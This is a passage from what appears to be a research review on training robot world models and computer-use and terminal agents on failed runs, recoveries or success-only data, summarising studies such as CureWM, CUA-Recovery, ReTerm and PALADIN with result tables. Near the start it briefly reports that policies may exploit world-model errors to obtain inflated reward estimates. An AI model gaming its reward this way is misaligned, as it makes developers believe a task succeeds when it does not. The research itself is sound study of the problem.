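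An agent that plans with the first model has no basis for choosing A over B. Reinforcement learning doesn't help, because it strengthens actions that do better than average, and here both are exactly average. If a small error gives B a value of 0.81, training will favour missing the glass. *Physical AI* (2026), a review, warns that policies may exploit such errors in a world model to get inflated reward estimates. A developer who tested a robot inside the first model would also measure 80% success for a policy that never lifts anything.

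The second model no longer overpredicts success, but it is just as useless for choosing actions. Anyone repairing a world model therefore has to show both that it predicts fewer successes and that it separates good actions from bad ones.

### How common the problem is

Yang and colleagues tested 12 configurations of video models. They took actions that complete a task and, keeping the scene the same, altered them in one of six ways: gripping too weakly, letting go early, letting the object slip on the way, shaking on contact, tilting the wrist, or overshooting on the approach. Automated judges, which agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time, then decided whether the predicted video still showed success. A model's failure preservation score is the share of failing actions that it correctly showed failing.

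The six configurations that take raw motor commands scored between 12.8% and 48.7%. The six that take written instructions scored higher, between 30.8% and 87.2%, perhaps because a written instruction can specify that the gripper lets go too soon. The top score should be treated with caution because it came from Wan 2.1, whose videos, the team warns, can be too implausible to show a recognisable success.

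The most relevant result comes from tests of DreamDojo, a robot world model, before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, most of which show successful attempts.

| DreamDojo model | Tasks completed when the action is good | Failures preserved when it is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, before | 14% | 48.7% |
| 2 billion parameters, after | 92% | 23.1% |
| 14 billion parameters, before | 18% | 12.8% |
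| 14 billion parameters, after | 92% | 12.8% |

The extra training made both models much better at showing tasks that go well, but the smaller one lost about half of its ability to show failure. Part of that loss may be trivial, since a model that rarely completes a task has fewer chances to complete one wrongly. The percentages look like fractions of about 39 test cases, which would mean the smaller model went from predicting 19 failures correctly to predicting 9. Nobody trained a third version with failures in the mixture, so these results alone can't show that including them would have helped.

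### Making failures from successful demonstrations

Xu and colleagues ran that kind of test. They call their method CureWM, and its steps are:

1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment in it, such as the grasp.
2. Alter the actions from that moment on, in one of the six ways from *MiraBench* and at several levels of severity. Leave the earlier actions alone.
3. Carry out the altered sequence in a simulator or on a real robot, and record whether the task succeeds.
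4. Train the released world model further on the failures, the altered sequences that still succeeded, and its original data. Failures get a target value of 0.

The third step matters because nobody can reliably predict which changes will cause a failure. In the test set, weakening the grip at a severity of 0.4 caused no failures in 56 attempts, but at 0.6 it caused 40.

The main experiments used Cosmos Policy, a model that chooses a robot's actions and predicts the resulting images and the value of an action. Its tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. The team made 242 failures and 580 altered successes for training, and 484 failures and 1,196 successes from other demonstrations for testing.

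They measured optimism as the share of failing actions to which the model gave a value above 0.5. The value gap is

Δ = average of [V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻)],

where V is the predicted value, a⁺ is an action that succeeds and a⁻ is one that fails from the same starting point x. The glass example has an optimism of 100% and a gap of 0.

| Model | Optimism | Value gap | AUROC | False alarms on successes |
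|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 79.1% | 0.002 | 0.497 | 30.5% |
| Trained further on the original data | 79.5% | 0.003 | 0.495 | 31.0% |
| CureWM, main model | 30.2% | 0.282 | 0.743 | 38.0% |

Before the repair, the model did about as well as chance at telling failing actions from successful ones, and their average values were 0.60 and 0.61. After the repair, the average fell to 0.30 for failing actions but only to 0.58 for successful ones. The model had become better at telling them apart, although an AUROC of 0.743 still leaves many errors.

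The main model happened to have the lowest optimism of the four that the team trained. The other three had optimism of 37.6%, 40.9% and 43.0%. The rise in false alarms came mostly from sequences with a tilted wrist. Among those that succeeded, the share that the model wrongly expected to fail rose from 35% to 68%. The model had apparently learned that tilting the wrist can cause failure, but not how much tilt a task can tolerate.

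The test was also not fully independent of the training data. The demonstrations behind the test failures were not used to make training failures, but most were in the model's original training data. Only 53 of the 484 test failures came from demonstrations outside that data. On those 53, optimism fell from 28.3% to 11.3%, but they came from just three demonstrations.

The repair carried over only partly to other tasks. On two other sets of LIBERO tasks, for which the team had made no training failures, AUROC rose from 0.522 to 0.629 and from 0.466 to 0.587. On a third set it stayed near chance, at 0.493. Optimism on that set was only 2.5%, but the model also gave a low value to 99% of the successes, like the pessimistic model in the glass example.

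Learning about one type of mistake did not always help the model with another. When the team left out all training failures with a weak grip or an early release, optimism about those failures still fell. When they left out wrist tilt, optimism about it fell slightly on one group of failures but rose from 58% to 70% on another. Filtering out one kind of accident could therefore leave a model too optimistic about it, even if other kinds remain in the training data.

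### Why the starting point matters

The original training data already included 300 failed attempts among its 2,000 recordings, so a shortage of failures can't be the whole reason the released model was guessing. Repeating those 300 failures more often in training hardly helped, leaving optimism at 78.3%.

To test whether the kind of failure matters, the team let the released policy attempt the tasks 8,000 times and collected 238 new failures. They compared training on 140 of these with training on 140 failures made by altering demonstrations. Both training sets had the same number of failures for each task and the same 580 altered successes, and the amount of training was the same.

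| Failures added | Average value of failing actions | Average value of successful actions | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 0.597 | 0.003 |
| 140 new failures by the policy | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.014 |
| 140 altered demonstrations | 0.463 | 0.587 | 0.124 |

Training on the policy's own failures lowered the model's value estimates for all actions, while training on altered demonstrations lowered them mainly for failing actions. This is probably because an altered demonstration matches a successful one until the mistake, so only the later actions can explain the different outcome. The policy's failures differed from its successes from the first action, so a model could learn to recognise them by something other than the mistake.

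Xu and colleagues do not treat this as proven, because the two sets also differed in the type and timing of failures. The test itself favoured the altered demonstrations, since its 484 failures came from the same procedure. A fairer comparison would also test on failures that a policy produced itself.

Near misses were also valuable. Removing the 580 altered successes from training reduced the value gap from 0.282 to 0.152. Keeping them but labelling them all as failures, as an overcautious screener might, reduced it to 0.103. The model trained on those wrong labels was less optimistic about the failures in its training data than the properly trained one (10.3% against 16.9%), but only because it gave low values to successful actions too, averaging 0.147. This is direct evidence that it harms training when a classifier wrongly removes safe episodes that resemble dangerous ones, as in the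 worked example near the start.

The team also repaired a video-predicting model, Ctrl-World, for a real robot arm that had to pick up a cup and put it down. They counted a prediction as optimistic if its final image was closer to a recorded success than to the recorded failure. After further training on successes alone, 27 of 30 predictions for failing actions were optimistic, compared with 10 of 30 after CureWM. Three people who didn't know which model had made each video also judged the predictions for half of these actions. They saw success in 8 of 15 videos from the original model and in none after CureWM. The evidence covers one arm and ten demonstrations, and the repair did not clearly carry over to picking up a cube.

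### Better prediction without better control

Xu and colleagues found no improvement in a robot's choice of actions on LIBERO, even though a model that recognises bad actions should help a robot choose better ones. The released Cosmos Policy completed 98.7% of tasks. Further training on the original data lowered this to 96.8%, and CureWM lowered it to 96.6%. The tasks were already nearly solved, which left little room for improvement.

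On the harder kitchen tasks in RoboCasa, some of the repaired models clearly hurt performance. The first training mix contained failed and successful grasps but no drawers or doors, which a second mix added.

| Training | AUROC | Drawers opened | Double doors closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (as released) | 0.634 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasps, 5,000 steps | 0.674 | 17 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Grasps, 20,000 steps | 0.677 | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
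| Grasps, failed actions masked, 5,000 steps | 0.662 | 20 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Grasps, drawers and doors, 5,000 steps | 0.839 | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| Grasps, drawers and doors, 20,000 steps | 0.780 | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

After 5,000 steps on grasps alone, the robot opened 17 drawers instead of 28. Cosmos Policy uses one network to predict outcomes and choose actions, so training on a failed grasp also teaches it to copy that grasp. To prevent this, the team masked the loss on the failed actions but still trained the network to predict the images and value that followed them. This brought the doors back to 30 of 30 but the drawers only to 20, so copying seems to explain only part of the damage.

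Masking halved the model's sensitivity to altered actions on RoboCasa. On LIBERO it reduced the value gap only slightly, from 0.282 to 0.258, though the team didn't test whether it also helped control there. With 30 attempts per task, the smaller differences in the table could be chance, but the drop of 11 drawers is unlikely to be. Adding drawer and door recordings improved both prediction and control after 5,000 steps, but it also added data, so the gain may not come only from covering the right tasks. The team let the RoboCasa robot propose several actions and take the one with the highest predicted value, but this had no established benefit.

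Copying failed actions is not a concern when a model serves only as a simulator, because a separate policy picks the actions. Developers who combine the simulator and the policy in one network save computing power, but they have to keep the policy from copying the failures needed to train the simulator.

Another approach does not change the training data. *Causal-History Test-Time Scaling for Failure Recovery in Autoregressive World-Action Models* (2026) notes that a mistake in such combined models enters the history used for later predictions, as can also happen with software agents. When the robot stops making progress, the method drops the unreliable recent part of that history, compares several continuations and follows the best supported one.

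### Failing in the wrong way

A world model can correctly predict a policy's overall success rate but be wrong about how the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with two simulators and a real humanoid robot. In each comparison, the same policy attempted the same task from the same starting scene, once in the simulator or on the real robot and once on images generated by the world model.

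A robot's attempt can fail in planning, when it goes for the wrong object or does things in the wrong order, or in execution, when it tries the right thing but does it badly. On RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, the world models' average error in predicting how often these failures occur ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Suppose a robot drops a cloth that it should put in a basket, but the world model shows it grabbing the basket. Both attempts count as failures, but a developer who trusts the world model will try to fix the robot's planning instead of its grip.

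The models were also poor at showing the stage at which different policies fail, including the model that best tracked their success rates.

The last test covered small changes to a scene, such as moving the basket, that cause a policy to start failing. The team picked pairs of similar scenes between which the policy's real success rate dropped. In 95.2% of cases on RoboTwin, the world models underestimated the drop. A policy could therefore look ready for use in conditions where it would often fail. *WorldFailBench* did not vary the models' training data, so it doesn't show how much of this error comes from a lack of failures in that data.

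*ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) did vary the data. The team took successful grasps in a simulator, shifted the arm slightly so that it missed the object, and recorded the result. These failures made up 10% of the last round of training for a world model meant for testing robot policies. The team compared predicted with real success rates for three policies on four tasks. Adding failures raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95. But the correlation can be high even when the predicted rates are inflated, and the lines fitted to the results changed more.

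| Real success rate | Predicted without added failures | Predicted with added failures |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 19% |
| 50% | 56% | 52% |
| 90% | 87% | 84% |

Training on the failures mainly corrected the scores of weak policies, which are the ones a developer most needs to catch. Because the failures came from a simulator and a different robot, a developer may not need to stage accidents on the target robot. However, the lines are based on only 12 pairs of policy and task.

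### A model adapted on successes alone

The best counter-evidence comes from Prophet, a world model that Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying*. They trained it on more than 31 million sampled trajectories from many robots, then adapted it to BRIDGE, a collection of recordings of a robot arm, using only successful demonstrations. Given bad actions, the adapted model still produced realistic failures, in which the arm stopped short of an object or drifted away after touching it.

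The team showed these failures as examples and did not count how often Prophet got them right. But they also trained policies inside the model, and that provides a more demanding test. The policy makes several attempts at a task, a separate model scores each as a success or failure, and training uses

(R − average R) / spread of R,

where R is the score of one attempt and the average and spread are over the group. If Prophet had shown success every time, every attempt would have received 0 and the policy could not have learned anything. All three policies improved, both on simulated tasks after training in the BRIDGE version and on a real arm after training in a version adapted to the team's own recordings.

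| Policy | Simulated tasks, before and after | Real arm, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, 0.5 billion parameters | 23.3%, 41.0% | 35.8%, 60.4% |
| π0.5, 3 billion | 38.9%, 51.0% | 52.1%, 82.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 7 billion | 25.0%, 30.9% | 35.4%, 62.9% |

A world model adapted on successes can therefore tell good actions from bad ones well enough to be useful. It may still be unreliable, since a policy can learn even from a simulator that shows only some of the policy's failures. *MiraBench* did not test Prophet, so how often Prophet predicts success for actions that fail remains unmeasured.

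The broad early training is the most likely explanation. Prophet was trained on many robots moving in many ways, and may have learned what happens when a gripper closes on nothing. *DreamGen*'s video model similarly filled gaps with knowledge from internet video. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes another model that shows failures when given bad actions, and credits the model's earlier training for how it handles unfamiliar movements. But breadth can't be enough on its own, because DreamDojo also learned from many human videos, and its larger version preserved only 12.8% of failures.

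### Policies that learn from their own failures

A robot policy can also train on failures without a world model. Plain imitation would copy the mistakes, so developers usually discard failed attempts or give them little weight. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) instead kept all the data and labelled it. Their company, Physical Intelligence, let robots practise tasks such as folding laundry and making espresso, and people sometimes stepped in to correct them.

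A second network learned to estimate how far each situation was from success, on a scale from −1 to 0. The team used it to compute the advantage of an action,

A = rewards over the next few steps + V(later situation) − V(current situation),

which is positive when the robot makes more progress than expected. Suppose V is −0.5 now and the next few steps cost 0.05 in time. If V then rises to −0.4, the advantage is 0.05, and the action counts as good. If the robot drops the cup and V falls to −0.6, the advantage is −0.15. The policy trained on all the actions with a label for good or bad, and in use it received the good label. Korbak and colleagues' conditional training did much the same with sentences.

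On some of the hardest tasks, the full method more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. The method combined practice, human corrections and labels, so these figures don't show how much the failures contributed.

In *Learning from Failure*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile robot on five household tasks. A policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded in 41.3% of attempts. Labelling actions by advantage raised this to 61.3% after two rounds of practice, without human corrections. A method that gives bad actions less weight reached 60.0%, a difference of one attempt out of the 75 made with each method. On these tasks, keeping labelled failures was thus hardly better than mostly ignoring them.

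Chen and colleagues think the reason is that a failed attempt shows what to avoid but not what would have worked. Their method turns failures into examples of recovery. For each moment in a failed attempt, it finds a similar moment in a successful one and uses it to propose several new actions. A world model predicts the result of each, and a second model picks the most promising action. The policy then trains on that action instead of the failed one.

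| What the policy learned from failed attempts | Success on five tasks |
|---|---|
| Original actions, labelled by advantage | 62.7% |
| The action from the similar successful moment | 58.7% |
| A proposed action chosen at random | 52.0% |
| The proposed action with the lowest predicted value | 48.0% |
| The proposed action with the highest predicted value | 85.3% |

All five rows use the same practice attempts and models, so the difference comes from the choice of corrections. Using poor corrections gave worse results than using none. Across all seven tasks on two robots, the full method raised the success rate from 40% to 81%.

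The team also returned the robot to 30 failed situations and carried out the corrections to see whether it would recover. The top-ranked action led to success 19 times, the middle one 10 times and the lowest once, so the world model evidently ranked good actions above bad ones here. It had learned from about a million samples of human video and then from about 400 attempts by the robot itself, 27% of which failed. Without those 400 attempts, the final policy succeeded only 65.3% of the time. The attempts also taught the model how the robot moves, so the failures among them can't explain the whole difference.

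Corrections worked best for small mistakes. Among 37 failed attempts the team examined, all 14 with a small deviation produced usable corrections, compared with 10 of 15 with a larger one. In the other eight, the scene had changed so much that the task could no longer be completed. The method should have rejected all eight, but it produced corrections for three because its checks did not always detect irreversible damage. Such impossible corrections made up about 7% of all corrections used for training.

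## Computer-use agents trained on flawless runs or on recoveries

A computer-use agent's mistakes can be harder to notice than a robot's dropped cup, which appears in the next camera image. The agent might take a figure from the wrong year's tax return and build on it for dozens of steps with no obvious sign of the error. Developers of these agents also tend to discard failed runs before training, and several teams have measured how much this hurts performance.

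### Why developers keep only successful runs

A language-model agent works in a loop. It reads the task and issues a command or a mouse click, the surrounding software (the "harness") carries it out, and the result comes back as text or a screenshot. To train a smaller model (the student) for this work, developers usually have a stronger model (the teacher) attempt thousands of tasks. They then fine-tune the student to imitate the teacher's runs, a method called behaviour cloning.

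The standard training method is rejection sampling fine-tuning. A teacher model attempts each task several times (five in *FailForge* (2026), a project on coding agents), an automatic test checks each result, and the student trains only on the runs that pass. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives the usual reason for excluding failed runs, which is that the student learns to imitate their errors. It also reports that this method discards about 61% of collected runs, although in a manual check of 20 runs, at most 24% of the steps in the failed ones were mistakes. *Terminal Agents* lists failed installations, version conflicts and dead-end repairs among the events that best show recovery but rarely appear in training data.

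A successful run can contain mistakes. The teacher may mistype a command, read the error message, correct the command and still pass the test. A filter for success keeps runs like this and removes only those that fail the test. Dropping every run with an error message is much stricter, because it also removes runs in which the teacher recovered.

### Training with and without the failed runs

The largest comparison comes from NVIDIA's *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on command-line tasks and tested it on the 89 difficult tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. The model solved 12.4% of the tasks when trained on all 264,207 runs, but only 5.1% when trained on just the 83,448 successful runs. However, keeping only successful runs also removed 68% of the data. A milder filter, which dropped only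 unfinished runs, left 104,603 runs, and the model trained on them solved 6.7% of the tasks. This was hardly better than the result with the strict filter, which suggests that much of the loss came from having less data.

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) controlled for model size by training models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and testing them on the same benchmark.

| Training runs | Number of runs | Solved, 8 billion | Solved, 14 billion |
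|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| Smaller mixture | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Successful runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All, with failed runs penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

With training sets of equal size, both models scored 2.3 points lower when trained only on successful runs. That is a difference of two tasks on an 89-task benchmark, so the evidence is weak even though both models showed the same drop. Cheng and colleagues note that the failed runs also covered harder tasks, so filtering for success leaves easier tasks as well as fewer mistakes.

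Training the models to make the failed runs less likely (last row) did more harm than leaving those runs out, probably because most steps in a failed run are sensible and this training penalizes all of them.

### Taking over after a hidden mistake

None of these tests shows whether an agent can recover, because each starts from a fresh task and counts only the final result. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that starts after something has gone wrong. The agents control a simulated office worker's computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and shopping.

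To get long tasks in which a mistake could spread, the team joined shorter ones from an existing benchmark, MyPCBench. In a joined task, the agent has to find a value in one part and use it in the next. Software computed the correct value at every step in advance. Six agents then attempted the tasks, and the team compared each failed run with the correct values to find its root cause. The root cause was the earliest action that the agent never undid and without which it could still have finished the task. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes and checked the labels.

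In one failed run, an agent miscounted ten award categories as nine and ordered nine trophies. In another, the same agent typed a command that never reached the terminal, then waited 96 times for it to finish. Only 19.1% of the root causes were slips such as clicking the wrong button or mistyping a value. Planning and perception errors made up 57.3%, and the rest were stopping too early or running out of steps. The median mistake took 17 steps to become obvious.

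To create a test case, the team replays a failed run up to a point between 0 and 25 steps after the root cause, then hands control to an agent. In the main test, each agent takes over its own failed runs. It gets the task and the history, but no warning, and can take up to 100 more steps. It sees only the 20 most recent screenshots, so when it takes over near the 25-step limit, the screenshot showing the mistake is no longer available. A language model reads the agent's first three passages of reasoning and judges whether the agent suspects a problem in the earlier work. The team counts the task as complete if any of three attempts fully succeeds.

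The table gives the range of results over six takeover points, beside each agent's performance from a clean start on the shorter MyPCBench tasks.

| Agent | Completed from a clean start | Noticed the inherited error | Completed after takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 85.0% | 16.2–32.3% | 18.9–25.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.9% | 18.8–44.0% | 0–7.7% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66.9% | 7.8–18.5% | 7.4–23.1% |
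| EvoCUA-32B | 18.1% | 21.8–32.7% | 2.3–6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.2% | 14.3–25.8% | 0–1.2% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 5.1% | 14.1–26.1% | 0–0.9% |

Kimi-K3 completed two thirds of the ordinary tasks but never detected more than 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs. OpenCUA-72B completed hardly any tasks, yet it detected errors more often than Kimi-K3 at most takeover points. Skill at a task therefore seems to be a poor predictor of whether an agent will detect errors in its own earlier work.

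The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the clean-start tasks were shorter and every test case comes from a run in which the agent had already failed to correct its mistake. Strong agents correct their easy mistakes, so they are tested on the ones they find hardest to notice. They also fail less often, which leaves fewer cases. GPT 5.5 had only 69 across all six takeover points, so its percentage at each point is based on about a dozen cases.

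Noticing the error helped little. Averaged over the six agents, 15.6% of runs succeeded when the agent had noticed, compared with 12.2% when it hadn't. Many agents identified a problem but left the wrong data in place or repaired only some of its consequences. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed 44% of errors five steps after the mistake and completed none of those tasks. Since the judge reads only the first three passages of reasoning, some agents counted as not noticing may have noticed later. Even so, agents often recognised an error without recovering from it, much like the robot with good vision and no practised movements.

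### Making recoveries with hints that later disappear

A failed run doesn't contain a repair, so Hu and colleagues had to make the recoveries for their training set. They used separate tasks from those in the test. The model they planned to train, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, took over each failed run with help:

1. The first hint says which earlier step was wrong. The model gets eight attempts to complete the task.
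2. If they all fail, a second hint adds the evidence that contradicts that step, and the model gets eight more.
3. A third hint also identifies the affected data, for another eight attempts.
4. If the model still fails, a stronger teacher gets one attempt with the third hint.

The team keeps the first attempt that passes the task's automatic check. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 24 independent attempts about 92% of the time, so even a weak model can produce many usable recoveries. The teacher made about 3,350 attempts, so most of the 8,577 finished recoveries came from the model itself.

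Training then leaves the hints out. If l is the task instruction, H the history with the mistake in it and r the successful recovery, the loss is

−log π(r | l, H).

The model has to produce the recovery from the history alone, as it would in use. The team also deleted any information in the recoveries that could only have come from a hint. The mistaken steps are part of the history, H, so their loss is masked.

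Cheng and colleagues have some evidence that it helps to remove the teacher's guidance from the student's training data. Their teacher worked from step-by-step guidelines, and leaving these in the data lowered the student's score from 15.7% to 13.5%, again a difference of two tasks.

### Recoveries compared with successes

The recovery data could help simply because it gives the model more practice with this computer and these tasks. To test that, Hu and colleagues trained a second copy of the model on the same number of tokens from successful runs of the same training tasks, which started from a clean state and ran to completion. This is roughly the dataset that a filter for success would leave.

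They tested both copies on the original model's failed runs and on ordinary tasks. Odysseys is a set of 200 tasks on live websites, outside the environment the training data came from.

| Further training | Noticed the error | Partial credit after takeover | Completed after takeover | MyPCBench, clean start | Odysseys, clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
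| Successful runs | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recovery runs | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

Training on successful runs raised awareness by 3.7 points, while training on recovery runs raised it by 15.3. Neither the amount of training nor practice with the applications can explain the difference. On MyPCBench, the model trained on recoveries completed about 45 of 184 tasks, compared with about 25 for the model trained on successes. Odysseys is a more independent test, because the training tasks were built from MyPCBench. The model trained on recoveries also did better there, by a smaller margin of 6.5 points.

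It makes sense that recovery training also helps when an agent starts with no mistakes to fix. An agent will usually make some mistake during a long task, and if it can't recover, its errors compound, as they do for a self-driving car trained only on careful driving.

After training on recoveries, the model was barely better at completing a task that contained a hidden mistake. Its completion rate rose from 0.2% to 1.9%, and neither it nor the original model completed any task when 20 or more steps had passed since the mistake. The retrained model was much more likely to suspect that something was wrong and could do more of the remaining work, but it rarely repaired everything.

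Two other differences between the datasets could explain part of the gap. First, the model itself produced most of the recoveries, with hints. If stronger agents produced the successful runs, their style would have been less familiar to the model and perhaps harder to learn. Second, the recovery data may include harder tasks, because hints may have made recovery possible on tasks that no agent ever completed, which could not supply successful runs. The comparison also used only one base model and one round of training per dataset, but it is still the closest thing in this field to a direct test of what success-only training leaves out.

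The model trained on recoveries could also rescue other agents' runs. When it took over Kimi-K3's failures right after the mistake, it completed 16.6% of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. On EvoCUA-32B's failures, it completed 12.7%, while EvoCUA-32B completed 6.4%. These advantages faded when it took over later. Part of them may come from the change of agent, because a second model doesn't share all the weaknesses of the first. The comparison didn't include the untrained base model, so it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from training.

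### Terminal agents that learn from their own failures

*ReTerm* (Xie, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to command-line agents. Qwen3.5-9B attempted tasks, and the team saved a snapshot of the whole virtual machine whenever the model failed. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, continued from the snapshot. It was told that the attempt had failed but not why, so it had to find the fault by inspecting the files and the history. The team kept about 10,000 successful, orderly repairs and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 of them, computing the loss only on DeepSeek-V4-Pro's steps. As in DAgger, an expert supplied the right actions in situations that the learner itself had got into.

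Xie and colleagues then trained the model with reinforcement learning. The standard method, GRPO, scores each attempt against its group's average, as the training inside the Prophet world model did. They added groups in which every attempt starts from the same failed state, so the model also practises recovering from its latest failures. Each update used eight groups of ordinary tasks and two groups of recoveries, with 16 attempts per group.

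| Training | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| Fine-tuning on repairs | 25.8% |
| Standard GRPO | 28.0% |
| GRPO with recovery groups | 34.8% |

The last two rows give the best evidence, because both models had reinforcement learning and only one practised recovery. Their scores differ by about six tasks. Recovery practice may have helped partly because a failed attempt often leaves a hard task half finished, and continuing from there lets the model practise final steps it would seldom reach from the beginning. No model was fine-tuned on an equal number of successful runs, so the gain from 20.2% to 25.8% can't show that training on repairs works better than training on successes.

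Another limitation is that the training prompt told the model its previous attempt had failed, so ReTerm trains the model to repair errors more directly than to recognize them. In tests without that prompt, the final model recovered more often than the other models from all five types of error, but it recovered at most 32% of the time from each type except misuse of commands.

### Tools that break down

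*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) covers a different kind of failure, one the agent didn't cause. An agent calls an outside service, such as a weather database, and gets back a timeout, an error code or a garbled answer. It then has to retry, switch to another tool or admit that it can't finish the task. The team inserted such failures into existing recordings and had GPT-5 write the recoveries, which gave more than 50,000 training runs. In use, the agent also looks up the most similar of about 55 stored failures and follows its recorded recovery.

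The team compared it with an agent trained only on successful tool use. The table shows how often each version recovered from a failure.

| Base model | Successful runs only | PALADIN without the lookup | PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B | 32.8% | 61.4% | 89.7% |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 33.5% | 73.3% | 94.7% |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 51.4% | 81.2% | 96.1% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 49.2% | 48.6% | 79.8% |

About half of the headline rise from 32.8% to 89.7% comes from the lookup. Without it, training on recoveries still brought a large gain for three of the models, but none for Llama. The results for task completion are less favourable. Without the lookup, the Gemma version completed 57.3% of tasks, practically the same as the 57.4% for the agent trained on successes alone.

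The test also favors the method, because GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, using guidelines that listed the acceptable ways to recover. The datasets also differed in size. An agent gets a message when a tool times out, but not when it opens the wrong tax return. This difference probably explains much of the gap between recovery rates near 90% here and the single-digit rates for most agents in CUA-Recovery.

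### Evidence that mistakes teach little

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* They turned questions from the programming help site Stack Overflow into command-line tasks and collected successful runs by four teacher models on the same 8,100 tasks. They then trained student models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on each teacher's runs and tested them on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

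DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest of the four agents on the benchmark but was the best teacher. Its larger student solved 20.6% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, but its student solved only 15.5%. DeepSeek's runs were also the longest, so they may have contained more mistakes and corrections for the student to learn from. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways.

First, they had DeepSeek attempt 1,100 hard tasks five times each, and compared training student models on the shortest successful run for each task with training them on the longest. The longest runs had more turns with errors (3.8 versus 2.7) but produced slightly worse students. The larger student solved 12.7% of the benchmark after training on the longest runs and 13.9% after training on the shortest. For the smaller student, the figures were 5.2% and 6.0%.

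These gaps amount to about one task. The proportion of turns containing errors also barely differed, at about 30% in the shortest runs and 31% in the longest. The experiment shows that longer runs aren't automatically better, but it provides less evidence about mistakes.

Second, they removed every run in which the terminal had printed an error message, which left 1,700 of the 8,100 tasks. With DeepSeek as the teacher, the larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 19.1% and the smaller student's from 10.5% to 7.9%. With the other teachers, the larger student's score fell by 4 to 6 points. This is stronger evidence against the value of mistakes, because the student did nearly as well with no visible errors and 79% less data.

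How often the teacher inspected files before acting mattered more. DeepSeek tended to read a file before editing it and check the result afterwards. When the team kept these inspection steps visible but masked their loss, the larger student's score dropped from 20.6% to 13.8%. That removed 40% of the turns from the loss, but a smaller test with equal masking also suggested that inspections mattered. In that test, masking inspections of the files about to be changed lowered the score more than masking the same number at random (17.2% against 19.1%). Claude also became a better teacher when the team told it to inspect files first.

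Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, varied how much of each run the students learned from by cutting all runs off after a fixed number of tokens, which removes late repairs from the longer ones. They tested the students on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench and sorted the successes by whether the student had to recover from an error first.

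| Tokens kept | Successful attempts | Successes after an error | Share after an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 74% |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 74% |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 75% |

Longer runs led to more successful recoveries, but the share of successes that involved a recovery did not rise. The students seem to have become better agents in general, not better at recovery in particular. Beyond 12,000 tokens they also became too persistent, taking an average of 15.1 turns to succeed after an error, up from 12.6.

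Choosing among the long runs worked better than using them all. Dang and colleagues first trained a student model on the beginnings of runs, then only on the continuations to which it assigned the highest probability. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of successes from 110 to 126, or to 122 when using half of the long runs. This kind of filter could remove unusual repairs, but it improved results on this benchmark.

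### Passing a mistake and repairing a failure

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different mistakes. In a successful run by a good teacher, a typical error is a failed command that the terminal reports at once and the teacher corrects on the next turn. A student may need little training to do the same, because the message shows what went wrong. CUA-Recovery deals with unnoticed errors, often many steps old, in runs that had failed. Removing runs with error messages would keep a run in which the agent miscounted the trophies without triggering an error message and then corrected the order.

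A student trained on a whole successful run learns to copy a mistyped command along with its correction, and the harm from copying the mistake may cancel the benefit of learning the correction. CUA-Recovery and ReTerm instead compute the loss only on the recovery. Their mistakes also come from the student itself or from other agents that had failed at the task, so they may be closer than a strong teacher's mistakes to those the student will make in use.

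These differences explain only part of the disagreement. When both groups tested their models on new tasks, Yang and colleagues found that visible mistakes hardly mattered, while Hu and colleagues found that recoveries mattered a great deal. Run length may explain this. DeepSeek's runs averaged about 7 turns and the recovery runs averaged 60 steps, so an early mistake in a recovery run can affect far more of what follows.

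An agent has to check its earlier work to find a hidden mistake, so a recovery run probably contains many of the inspection steps that made DeepSeek a good teacher. If so, successful runs with a lot of careful checking might teach much of what recovery runs teach. Testing this would require training one student on careful successes and another on recoveries, with equal numbers of inspections, and then testing both on inherited errors.

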